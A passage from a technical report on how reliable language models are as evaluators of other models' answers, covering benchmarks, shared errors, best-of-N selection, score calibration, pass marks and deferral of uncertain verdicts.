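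A high correlation with gold scores doesn't rule out this problem. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5's totals correlated at 0.921 with the gold totals, although it accepted about a tenth of the absent claims. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator that misjudges a claim in one proposal will probably misjudge it in others.

### JudgeBench

To test for correctness rather than taste, Tan and colleagues collected questions with known answers from college-level exams, reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program graded the answers. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They also removed answers that the program had marked wrong only because of their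 format.

The result was 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, style gives little away.

Each evaluator judges every pair twice, once in each order. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues put the chance level at 50%, which is right for an evaluator whose guesses don't depend on the order. An evaluator that picked at random each time would score 25%. A score near 50% can therefore come from consistently choosing wrong answers or from choosing differently when the order changes.

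GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt. With a more elaborate prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and o3-mini scored 80.9%, the highest result in the paper. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Evaluators may have particular trouble judging answers from their own model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers, but only 44.8% on another 270 pairs that Tan and colleagues built from Claude's own answers. However, GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so Claude's pairs were probably harder in general.

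### RewardBench 2

Choosing among several answers is harder than choosing between two. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests evaluators on the harder task with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, an evaluator must find the one correct answer among four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. It tests whether an evaluator scores every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favoring one of the correct answers.

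| Domain | Source of the labels | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models that had to agree | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Precise instructions | A program that checked each instruction | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | Majority vote, then a manual check | 89.8% | 74.9% |
| Safety | Rubrics and human annotation | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Focus | Wrong answers responded to a slightly altered question | 80.5% | 86.2% |
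| Ties | Manual check | 81.1% | 83.7% |

Gemini averaged 79.5% and Claude 76.5%. Both trailed a much smaller *reward model*, a model trained only to score answers, which reached 84.1%. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each language model and reported the better result, which biases the language models' scores slightly upward.

Precise instructions include rules such as "answer without the letter u". Claude Opus 4 failed more than half the time to find the one answer that obeyed the rule. A short program can check the rule perfectly, so a system that receives such instructions should use one for this criterion.

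The factuality scores need more caution because language models also supplied the labels. If both labeling models accepted a false claim, an evaluator that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

### Results from 2026

Better criteria can improve an old evaluator, as GPT-4o's 73.3% on JudgeBench in Shen and colleagues' experiment showed.

Newer models still disagree with experts in specialized fields. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares evaluators' verdicts on rubric items with the majority verdict of legal experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a kappa of 0.726 and GPT-5.4 had 0.715. GPT-5.4 made about 1.3 false rejects for every false accept, while the Gemini and Claude evaluators made more than three. Zhu found that Claude Haiku 4.5 made more false accepts than false rejects, but the legal results show that developers can't assume evaluators always err toward leniency.

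Each evaluator agreed least with the experts on answers from its own provider's models. *Legal Research Bench* treats this as evidence against favoritism, but low agreement alone can't rule it out, because an evaluator that scored those answers too generously would also disagree with the experts.

### Solving the problem first

Tan and colleagues compared how often models solved the JudgeBench questions themselves with how often they picked the correct answer from a pair:

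| Model | Solved, all questions | Judged, all questions | Solved, programming | Judged, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

GPT-4o's overall scores for solving questions and judging answers are surprisingly close, since judging only requires a choice between two answers. Suppose it solved 54.6% of the questions and picked the right answer whenever it knew the solution. If it guessed on the rest, its judging score would be between 66% and 77%, depending on whether its guesses changed with the order of the answers. If its wrong solutions always matched the wrong answer in the pair, it would score 54.6%. Its actual score was much closer to 54.6%, so it may have preferred wrong answers that resembled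 its own mistakes, although the totals aren't enough to prove this.

Every model was worse at judging programs than at writing them, perhaps because an evaluator that only reads a program can easily miss a bug that a test would reveal. Mathematics, however, was easier to judge than to solve. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly.

Tan and colleagues also tested a prompt that makes the evaluator write its own answer before it compares the two candidate answers. GPT-4o's score rose from 50.9% to 56.6%, meaning it judged 20 more pairs correctly. It improved in every subject except programming, where it judged one fewer pair correctly. But the plain prompt didn't ask for any explanation, so the gain could come from the extra analysis rather than from solving the problem.

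Changing the amount of reasoning gives a cleaner comparison because the model and prompt stay the same. o3-mini scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% with low, medium and high reasoning effort. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that less reasoning did no harm when the evaluator already had the correct answer. These results suggest that reasoning helps most when the evaluator still has to work out the solution.

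### Giving the evaluator a reference answer

A correct *reference answer* should help an evaluator that can't solve the problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their evaluators a reference answer but didn't test them without one, so their experiment can't show how much it helped.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch ran a small controlled test in which they gave one evaluator the ideal response that a physician had written for each HealthBench conversation. Its accuracy rose only slightly, from 77.3% to 79.1%, or about seven more correct verdicts out of 406. They didn't test this with an ordinary language model. The criteria mostly check behavior, such as whether a reply asks for missing information, so an ideal response may help less than it would with factual questions.

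None of these experiments supplied a wrong reference. A wrong reference could do more harm than no reference, because an evaluator that relies on it will reject correct answers and accept answers that repeat its error. If the reference for the Moon question gave the cycle as 27.3 days, an evaluator might mark down the correct answer, 29.5 days, even if it would have accepted that answer without a reference. Sending the same wrong reference to a whole panel would push every evaluator toward the same mistake.

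A developer could measure this risk by replacing some correct references with plausible wrong ones and counting how many verdicts change. Having the evaluator solve the problem before it receives the reference might help it detect a conflict between its own answer and the reference, but the developer would need to test that too.

A system like DecentLLMs would rarely have a reliable reference answer, because a model that could write one could answer the user directly. References are more useful when the correct result is short and already known, such as a final number, and the proposals contain long explanations.

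### Do different evaluators make different mistakes?

If evaluators can't always recognize a correct answer, adding a second evaluator should help, provided it makes different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with three language models from their developers' cheaper ranges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two *decision models* (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The language models reason before they answer, so one might expect the two kinds to fail on different cases.

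The main runs took place in September 2026, and Rao and Callison-Burch added the Decider in October. Each evaluator judged 5,003 answer-criterion pairs. The pairs came from seven benchmarks with human judgments, which Rao and Callison-Burch divided into nine sets. All the evaluators received the same criterion descriptions, with no examples.

Two sets had yes/no criteria. On chemistry answers, the three language models matched the gold labels 76 to 79% of the time, compared with 81% for Jev and 80% for the Decider. On HealthBench, the language models scored 70 to 80%, compared with 77% for Jev and 75% for the Decider. Rao and Callison-Burch also checked individual physicians against their colleagues on the 50 HealthBench pairs that at least three physicians had judged. The physicians scored 87.3%, but the sample was too small to show a reliable difference from any evaluator.

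The other seven sets used mostly graded scales. The last two columns below show the average quadratic weighted kappa among the four evaluators (Jev and the language models) and between those evaluators and the human labels.

| Set | Language models' exact accuracy | One human rater's exact accuracy | Agreement among evaluators | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 14–30% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
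| FED-Turn (chat replies) | 58–61% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole chats) | 47–57% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant answers) | 39–55% | Not available | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| LFQA (long explanations) | 65–72% | 55% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| USR-TC (chat replies) | 59–66% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| USR-PC (chat replies) | 58–61% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In every set, the evaluators agreed more with one another than with the human labels. This was also true when the Decider replaced Jev.

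Rao and Callison-Burch then looked at the 12 errors Jev was most confident about in each graded set, 84 in all. Each language model judged the same cases, and 242 of the 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how many would match by chance, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each language model gave that wrong answer elsewhere, on the same criterion and with the same gold label. This baseline, which accounts for any excessive strictness the evaluators share, was 50.3%.

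The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. When three stronger models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) judged the same cases, 94.8% of their verdicts repeated Jev's confident errors. With more reasoning, the original three models repeated 97.2%.

The 96.0% figure applies only to the errors Jev was most confident about. Across all of Jev's errors, the share that the language models repeated was 19 to 34 percentage points above the baseline in six of the graded sets and 9 points above it on ELLIPSE.

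Shared errors limit how much a second evaluator can help. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a *cascade*, in which a decision model judges first and a language model takes over when the decision model is uncertain. A cascade keeps the decision model's confident verdicts, where shared errors are hardest to notice. With the original three language models as the second stage, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single evaluator by more than 2.7 points, even with the best possible threshold. With the Decider first, the largest gain was 1.7 points, mainly because the Decider was already the best evaluator on most sets.

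Cascades were more useful for saving money. Jev judged all nine sets for about six cents, while the three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Cascades that matched the best language model usually cost less than half as much as using that model for everything.

### Were the human labels right?

Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors in sets with several raters, 62 were on cases where the raters had disagreed, and in such cases a reasonable verdict can differ from the gold label.

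In other cases the evaluators seem to have been right. One LFQA answer claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of its three raters judged it entirely accurate, while Jev and all three language models rated it only partially accurate. In 18 USR-TC cases, the question was whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but no fact had been given. The human verdict was yes in all 18, while Jev answered no in 16 and each language model answered no in 12 or 13.

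Random errors in the labels can't fully explain these results, however. Such errors should make evaluators look too generous about as often as too strict, but 99.5% of Jev's errors on ELLIPSE were too strict. On factual accuracy in LFQA, Jev matched 46% of the labels when raters disagreed and only 17% when they were unanimous. Random label errors would produce the opposite pattern.

Alternatively, the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, and its raters were trained to score such essays. The evaluators saw only descriptions such as "some errors in grammar and usage". A trained rater may judge what counts as "some" by what is typical for English learners of that age.

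The evaluators may rank the essays well but score them all too low. Adding one level to every score raised Jev's exact accuracy from 13% to 50%, close to a human rater's 51%. Jev's scores, averaged over the criteria, also ranked the essays about as well as one human rater's did. Its low accuracy on ELLIPSE would therefore matter much more when applying a fixed pass mark than when choosing the best essay.

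The Decider doesn't fit this explanation. It received the same descriptions, yet it reached 47% exact accuracy on ELLIPSE without adjustment, and 51% with another form of the question. Nothing Perplexity has disclosed about the Decider's training explains this result.

HelpSteer2 shows a different problem with human labels. Always guessing the most common level for each criterion was right 60.0% of the time, better than Jev and all three language models. Only the Decider did better, at 63.1%, and its training data included HelpSteer2 labels. The constant guess has an unfair advantage because it takes the most common levels from the test labels. It also can't rank answers. The labels are also a poor test of correctness. The "correctness" ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings of overall helpfulness, so the raters may have mostly judged whether they liked an answer.

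Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that evaluators may apply criteria too literally, avoid top scores, or share tendencies from similar training data. For example, Perplexity trained the Decider partly on examples labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model closely related to Luna. The study can't separate these causes, and it includes only two decision models. Its results still show that agreement between evaluators is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. Developers need gold labels that don't come from similar models to detect mistakes that evaluators share.

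### Why the highest score can be misleading

Even independent errors do more harm when a system picks the highest-scoring answer from many candidates, because this selects for answers the evaluator happens to overrate as well as for good ones.

Suppose an evaluator always gives correct answers 15 out of 20. It gives most wrong answers 8, but it overrates one wrong answer in ten and gives it 20. On average, wrong answers score only 9.2, and a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 90% of the time. By the usual measures, this is a good evaluator. But a single overrated answer beats every correct one, so the chance of choosing a wrong answer rises with the number of wrong proposals:

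| Wrong proposals | Chance that a wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 9 | 61% |

With *n* wrong proposals, the chance is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Adding more correct answers doesn't help in this example, because they all score 15.

The formula assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent. If all nine wrong proposals contain the same mistake, the evaluator will probably overrate all of them or none, and the risk stays near 10%. More varied wrong proposals therefore give the evaluator more chances to make a serious error. The errors of real evaluators fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared.

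Choosing the highest-scoring proposal also inflates the winning score. If ten proposals each deserve 12 and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3, the highest score will average about 16.6. A developer who checks only that score will think the proposal is much better than it is.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) measured a drop in accuracy when evaluators of research agents had to find the sound result among four to seven flawed alternatives instead of judging one pair at a time. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because an evaluator that picks the sound result in 90% of independent pairwise comparisons would pick it over all four alternatives 66% of the time and over all seven 48% of the time.

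### Average agreement and choosing the best answer

Tests of average agreement can hide an evaluator's failure to rank answers to the same question correctly, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 90 and 80 out of 100, while two answers to a hard question deserve 30 and 20. An evaluator gives them 85, 90, 25 and 30, in that order. Its scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, but it scores the worse answer higher on both questions. The correlation is high only because the evaluator gives lower scores to the answers to the hard question, which are worse.

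Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but this fell to 0.27 after Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

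Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible improvement the evaluator captured:

recovery = (Q_evaluator − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Each Q is the average quality of answers chosen in one of three ways: by the evaluator's score, at random, or by always taking the best one. Recovery was 21.0%, so choosing by score improved on random choice by only about a fifth as much as a perfect evaluator would have.

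Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. In Landesberg's example, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If they all get the same score, choosing one at random gives an average quality of about 0.74, even though one answer is clearly better.

The candidates were also unusually similar, because three of the four came from the same Llama model. Including deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the evaluator was no better at separating the similar candidates. A test with many obviously bad answers can therefore make an evaluator look much better at choosing among serious answers than it is.

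Landesberg repeated the test with five evaluators on up to 500 prompts:

| Evaluator | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every evaluator had a lower correlation within prompts than across them, but GPT-5.2 still captured most of the possible gain, so the problem is more serious for some evaluators than for others. The reference scores were imperfect and measured general quality, so these figures don't show how often an evaluator chooses a correct answer. The experiment also kept the number of candidates fixed, so it doesn't show how overrating grows as a system adds more.

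Asking the evaluator which of two answers is better, instead of scoring each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. But when Landesberg compared every pair among four answers and accounted for the extra tokens, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Rescaling the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged, because it didn't change which answer scored highest.

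Developers should therefore test an evaluator on several realistic answers to each question and count how often its top choice is correct. If answers have a short final result, the system can also add up the scores of all proposals that reach the same result. In the earlier example, two correct proposals would together score 30 and beat a single overrated answer that scored 20. Adding scores fails when several workers make the same mistake and the evaluator overrates it each time.

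## Where should the pass mark be set, and how is it checked?

A system only needs scores in the right order to pick the best of ten proposals, but it needs a pass mark to reject bad ones, so the level of the scores matters too. In Jo's example with ten answers, the final scores mostly ranked correct answers above wrong ones, but no pass mark would have separated the two groups. A mark of 60 out of 100 would have accepted worker 8's wrong answer, which scored 83.0, and rejected worker 3's correct one, which scored 55.6. Evaluators gave the winning answer totals from 66 to 100, so at least one honest evaluator would have rejected it with a mark of 70.

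ROC-AUC averages over every possible mark, so it doesn't determine the error rates at any particular one. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested two decision models, Laya and Jev, on recognizing texts that fit none of the available categories. On the TREC question set, Laya ranked slightly better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.865 against Jev's 0.846. Each model had its own threshold, set on 60 labeled questions so that it wrongly rejected at most 5% of the questions that fit a category. On new questions, Laya caught 33.9% of those that fit no category, and Jev caught 45.0%. The 5% limit didn't always hold on new texts. On a set of texts labeled by emotion, Laya wrongly rejected 5.8%.

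### Evaluators that rank alike and score apart

Severity is the most common reason why a good ranking goes with bad decisions. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, the 12 evaluators' totals correlated with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, so by that measure there was little to choose between them. But their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Here are six of them:

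| Evaluator | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Correlation misses these differences because shifting every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Trained people differ much less than the evaluators. On four sets of English essays, two human raters' average scores were about 1% of the scale apart, while the averages of 11 evaluators spanned 15 to 33% of it. Comparing the range of 11 evaluators with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the evaluators' averages was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the gap between the two people.

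When the pass mark is fixed, a severe evaluator fails answers that should pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were passed by the human reference but failed by Nova Lite, and 1% were wrongly passed. The false-reject rate was therefore at least 56%, since it is calculated only over the essays that the reference passed.

### Calibrating the scores

The simplest remedy is to have people score a sample, find the difference between their average score and the evaluator's, and shift all the evaluator's scores by that amount. With a sample of 100 essays, this cut the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. The share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of the essays.

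The false accepts are more serious than their share of all essays suggests. At least 56% of the essays passed the reference, so at most 44% should have failed. If Nova Lite wrongly passed 16% of all the essays, it passed over a third of those that should have failed. A shift can correct an evaluator's average but not the order in which it ranks the essays.

Ten human-scored essays gave most of the benefit. Averaged over the evaluators, the root-mean-square error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten essays and to 160 with 100. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them reduced it to 154, but that further improvement is too small to be sure of. Matching ranks, the approach in *Quantiles, Not Points*, did worse, with an error of 178, probably because 100 essays are too few to estimate a distribution of scores.

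A single shift also assumes that an evaluator is equally harsh on good and bad work. The evaluators scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this difference comes from errors in the human scores, since an essay can be placed in the top fifth because its human score was too high. To address this, Sunkavalli repeated the test on the English essays, using one rater's scores to group them and the other's to measure the evaluators' errors. The pattern held on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other. A developer who cares about one pass mark should therefore include plenty of answers near that mark in the calibration sample.

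The correction may not hold if the prompt changes. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the evaluators in nearly the same order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56).

The audit is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who tested these remedies after completing the preregistered analysis. Its Portuguese reference scores also contain error, so some of Nova Lite's apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference. The scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no information about the rater. But reference error can't explain the whole problem. On one English set, with a trained rater's scores as the reference, a second trained rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while uncalibrated evaluators wrongly failed 11 to 86%, with a median of 66%.

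### Consistency is not accuracy

Averaging repeated scores from the same evaluator makes the result more stable but doesn't correct for how harsh or lenient the evaluator is. In the audit, nine of the 12 evaluators were already consistent enough by a common standard after one call, and the other three were after two.

Developers sometimes report a coefficient of internal consistency instead, which needs no gold labels. For a checklist of yes/no items, the usual one is KR-20:

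KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

Here K is the number of items, p_j is the share of answers that the evaluator credits with item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. Suppose a perfect evaluator uses a ten-item checklist. If half the answers contain all ten items and half contain none, each p_j is 0.5, the variance is 25 and the coefficient is 1. If each answer instead has an independent 50% chance of containing each item, the variance is 2.5 and the coefficient is 0. The evaluator makes no mistakes in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the answers.

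Zhu's experiment shows the same problem with a real evaluator. The coefficient was about 0.52 for both Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and the error-free gold verdicts, but they matched partly by chance. Random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47 on average, but Haiku's errors tended to fall in the same answers, which raised it again. In simulations with Haiku's overall error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

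The coefficient compares variation between answers with variation between items, and the evaluator's mistakes are mixed into both. No formula can separate out those mistakes when the data come from one evaluator with one prompt. To do that, a developer needs gold labels or scores from several wordings of the prompt, and Zhu found in simulation that three wordings give only a rough estimate.

Coefficients that take the pass mark into account can mislead too. With a pass mark of five claims out of ten, Haiku's pass/fail decisions matched the gold ones 92.8% of the time, but a "dependability index" calculated from its verdicts was only 0.60. The index was lower still, at 0.54, for the gold verdicts, which contain no errors. The study covers only one model and 13 questions, so Haiku's error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the argument about coefficients doesn't depend on those rates.

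### Collecting a labeled sample

To check a pass mark, a developer needs answers with gold labels, including enough bad ones. If most of the sample is good, an evaluator can have high *accuracy* while barely telling good answers from bad. For example, if 95% of answers are valid, an evaluator that accepts 95% of the valid ones and 85% of the invalid ones is 91% accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends looking at the gap between the two acceptance rates, which here is only 10 percentage points.

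When 5% of proposals are invalid, it takes about 1,000 random proposals to find 50 invalid ones. Adding bad answers deliberately takes less work. This doesn't distort the two error rates, because the false-accept rate uses only invalid answers and the false-reject rate only valid ones. But the added answers must resemble the invalid proposals the system will actually receive, since obviously bad ones make an evaluator look better than it is.

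A small sample leaves the false-accept rate very uncertain. An evaluator that accepts 5 of 50 invalid answers has an observed rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 22%. With 20 of 200, it runs from 6 to 15%. Even an evaluator that accepts none of 20 invalid answers could have a true rate of 14%. These intervals assume independent answers and should be wider if the sample contains several answers to each question. Zhu accounted for this by resampling whole questions, which gave an interval of 5.5 to 15.5% for Haiku's false-accept rate of 10.4%.

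The developer should calculate the rates for each criterion and for the final decision. Haiku was wrong on 4.7% of all claims but 14.4% of those listed first, a difference that an overall rate hides. The developer should also count replies that the program can't read. Haiku's replies were unreadable for 30 of 210 answers, and counting those as wrong decisions lowers its pass/fail accuracy from 92.8% to 79.5%.

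An evaluator's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring an evaluator on one model's answers and applying the result to another's without justification. If a system has several kinds of workers, the sample should include answers from each kind.

### When invalid proposals are rare

The same error rates can lead to very different results depending on how many proposals are invalid. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals are invalid, and that an evaluator catches 90% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. On average it rejects 4.5 invalid proposals and 4.75 valid ones, so about half of its rejections are mistakes. The table shows what happens when invalid proposals are more common:

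| Invalid proposals per 100 | Invalid ones rejected | Valid ones rejected | Share of rejections that are valid | Share of acceptances that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 51% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 18% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 5% | 9.5% |

A system that needs only one good answer can accept the results in the first row, since it still has about 90 valid proposals and very few invalid ones. If it also fines workers for rejected proposals or sends each rejection to a person for review, half of those fines or reviews will be unwarranted.

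Real evaluators can be much worse. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models spot fabricated citations. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of them but also flagged 41.1% of the genuine ones. In the benchmark, where just over half the citations were fabricated, about 71% of its flags were right. If only 2% were fabricated, 4% of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fabrications but flagged 5.0% of the genuine citations, so about 16% of its flags would be right if 2% were fabricated. When invalid answers are rare, lowering the false-reject rate raises the share of flags that are right more than catching more invalid answers does.

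A developer often doesn't know how many proposals are invalid, and the evaluator's acceptance rate is a biased estimate. In the first row of the table, it accepts 90.75% of proposals although 95% are valid. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this with a formula originally used for diagnostic and screening tests:

share valid = (A − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)

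A is the acceptance rate, FA the false-accept rate and FR the false-reject rate. In the example, (0.9075 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.95, the true share of valid answers. The denominator is the gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid answers. If that gap is only 0.10, a one-percentage-point error in A changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

The error rates are estimated from the labeled sample, so their uncertainty adds to the uncertainty of any result calculated from them. In one of the paper's examples, the evaluator wrongly accepts 30% of invalid answers and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones, and getting an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 labeled answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten valid and ten invalid answers, then labeling more of whichever kind would narrow the interval faster.

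*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a model fails too often. With the error rates in the example, a developer who tolerates 5% invalid answers should compare the evaluator's rejection rate with 9.25%, the highest rate expected at that tolerance.

### Choosing the mark from the costs

The best mark depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose accepting an invalid proposal does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a valid one, and a labeled sample has given these error rates. The last two columns show the total cost per 100 proposals, where rejecting one valid proposal costs 1:

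| Pass mark (out of 20) | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Cost with 5 invalid | Cost with 50 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2% | 31.9 | 301 |
| 12 | 20% | 4% | 23.8 | 202 |
| 14 | 10% | 9% | 18.6 | 104.5 |
| 16 | 4% | 20% | 23.0 | 50 |

With a pass mark of 14 and 5 invalid proposals, the evaluator accepts 0.5 invalid proposals and rejects 8.55 valid ones. If accepting an invalid proposal counts 20 times as much as rejecting a valid one, the total is 20 × 0.5 + 8.55, or about 18.6. That is the lowest total in the table for 5 invalid proposals, but with 50 a mark of 16 is much better. If both mistakes counted equally and 5 proposals were invalid, a mark of 10 would be best, with a total of 3.4. Accepting everything would give a total of 5, so the evaluator would hardly be worth running.

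As with gates, a false reject does less harm when other valid proposals remain, so a system like DecentLLMs could set a fairly high pass mark if its workers usually produce several good answers.

The developer should choose the pass mark using one part of the labeled sample and measure its error rates on another. When many marks are compared, the best one does well partly by chance, so its error rates on the first part will tend to be lower than on new answers.

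### Leaving uncertain cases undecided

A single mark forces a decision on every proposal. The alternative is *deferral*, in which the evaluator decides only when it is confident enough and the system passes the rest to a stronger model or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a labeled sample to set the required confidence as follows:

1. Start with a very strict threshold and take only the verdicts whose confidence exceeds it.
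2. Count how many of those verdicts disagree with people, and calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
3. Lower the threshold a little and repeat, as long as the bound stays within the chosen limit.
4. Keep the last threshold that met the limit.

The upper bound guards against a lucky sample. A developer needs 59 verdicts with no errors, or 93 with one, to conclude with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%.

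Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries, using GPT-4 and two cheaper models, with 500 labeled pairs and a target of 90% agreement with people. The method decided 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement instead of its upper bound, GPT-4 decided 57.7% of the pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. The models are old and the test concerns preferences, so the coverage is a poor guide to how many proposals a current evaluator could decide, but the upper bound is useful whichever model is used.

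The method also needs a useful measure of confidence. GPT-4's own probabilities were too high, so Jung and colleagues showed it examples of choices by several people, one person at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement on one benchmark. People also disagreed more on the cases the method deferred.

*SCOPE* (2026) also defers uncertain pairwise verdicts, but it limits the error rate only on average over possible labeled samples. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply deferral to a task closer to accepting proposals, deciding whether an answer is correct. If the evaluator is unsure, it gets web search results and tries again, and it defers only if it is still unsure. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers the evaluator Qwen3-14B decided on two sets of questions:

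| Limit on the error rate | TriviaQA (easier) | HotpotQA (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

The average error rate stayed within the limit in every test, but under a strict limit the evaluator decided almost none of the answers to the harder questions. Searching helped a lot. Without it, the evaluator decided only 35% of the HotpotQA answers at the 20% limit. The gold labels probably contain some errors, because they came from a small language model that compared each answer with a reference.

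The limit covers the error rate across all verdicts, which isn't enough when false accepts are the main concern. If 90 of 100 decided answers are valid and the evaluator accepts all 100, its error rate is 10% but its false-accept rate is 100%. A developer can bound the error rate on invalid answers alone in the same way, but this requires more labeled invalid answers.

Deferral also can't catch mistakes that the evaluator makes confidently. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a panel that sometimes declared a claim supported or refuted when it should have given a noncommittal verdict. The panel's confidence averaged 0.90 on 28 such mistakes and 0.93 on 78 correct verdicts, so no threshold in the tested range removed the mistakes without also removing correct verdicts. Passing a confident mistake to another model may not help either, as the tests of shared errors showed.

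### Rechecking after a change

A pass mark that works today can fail when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in all of them:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
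| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |

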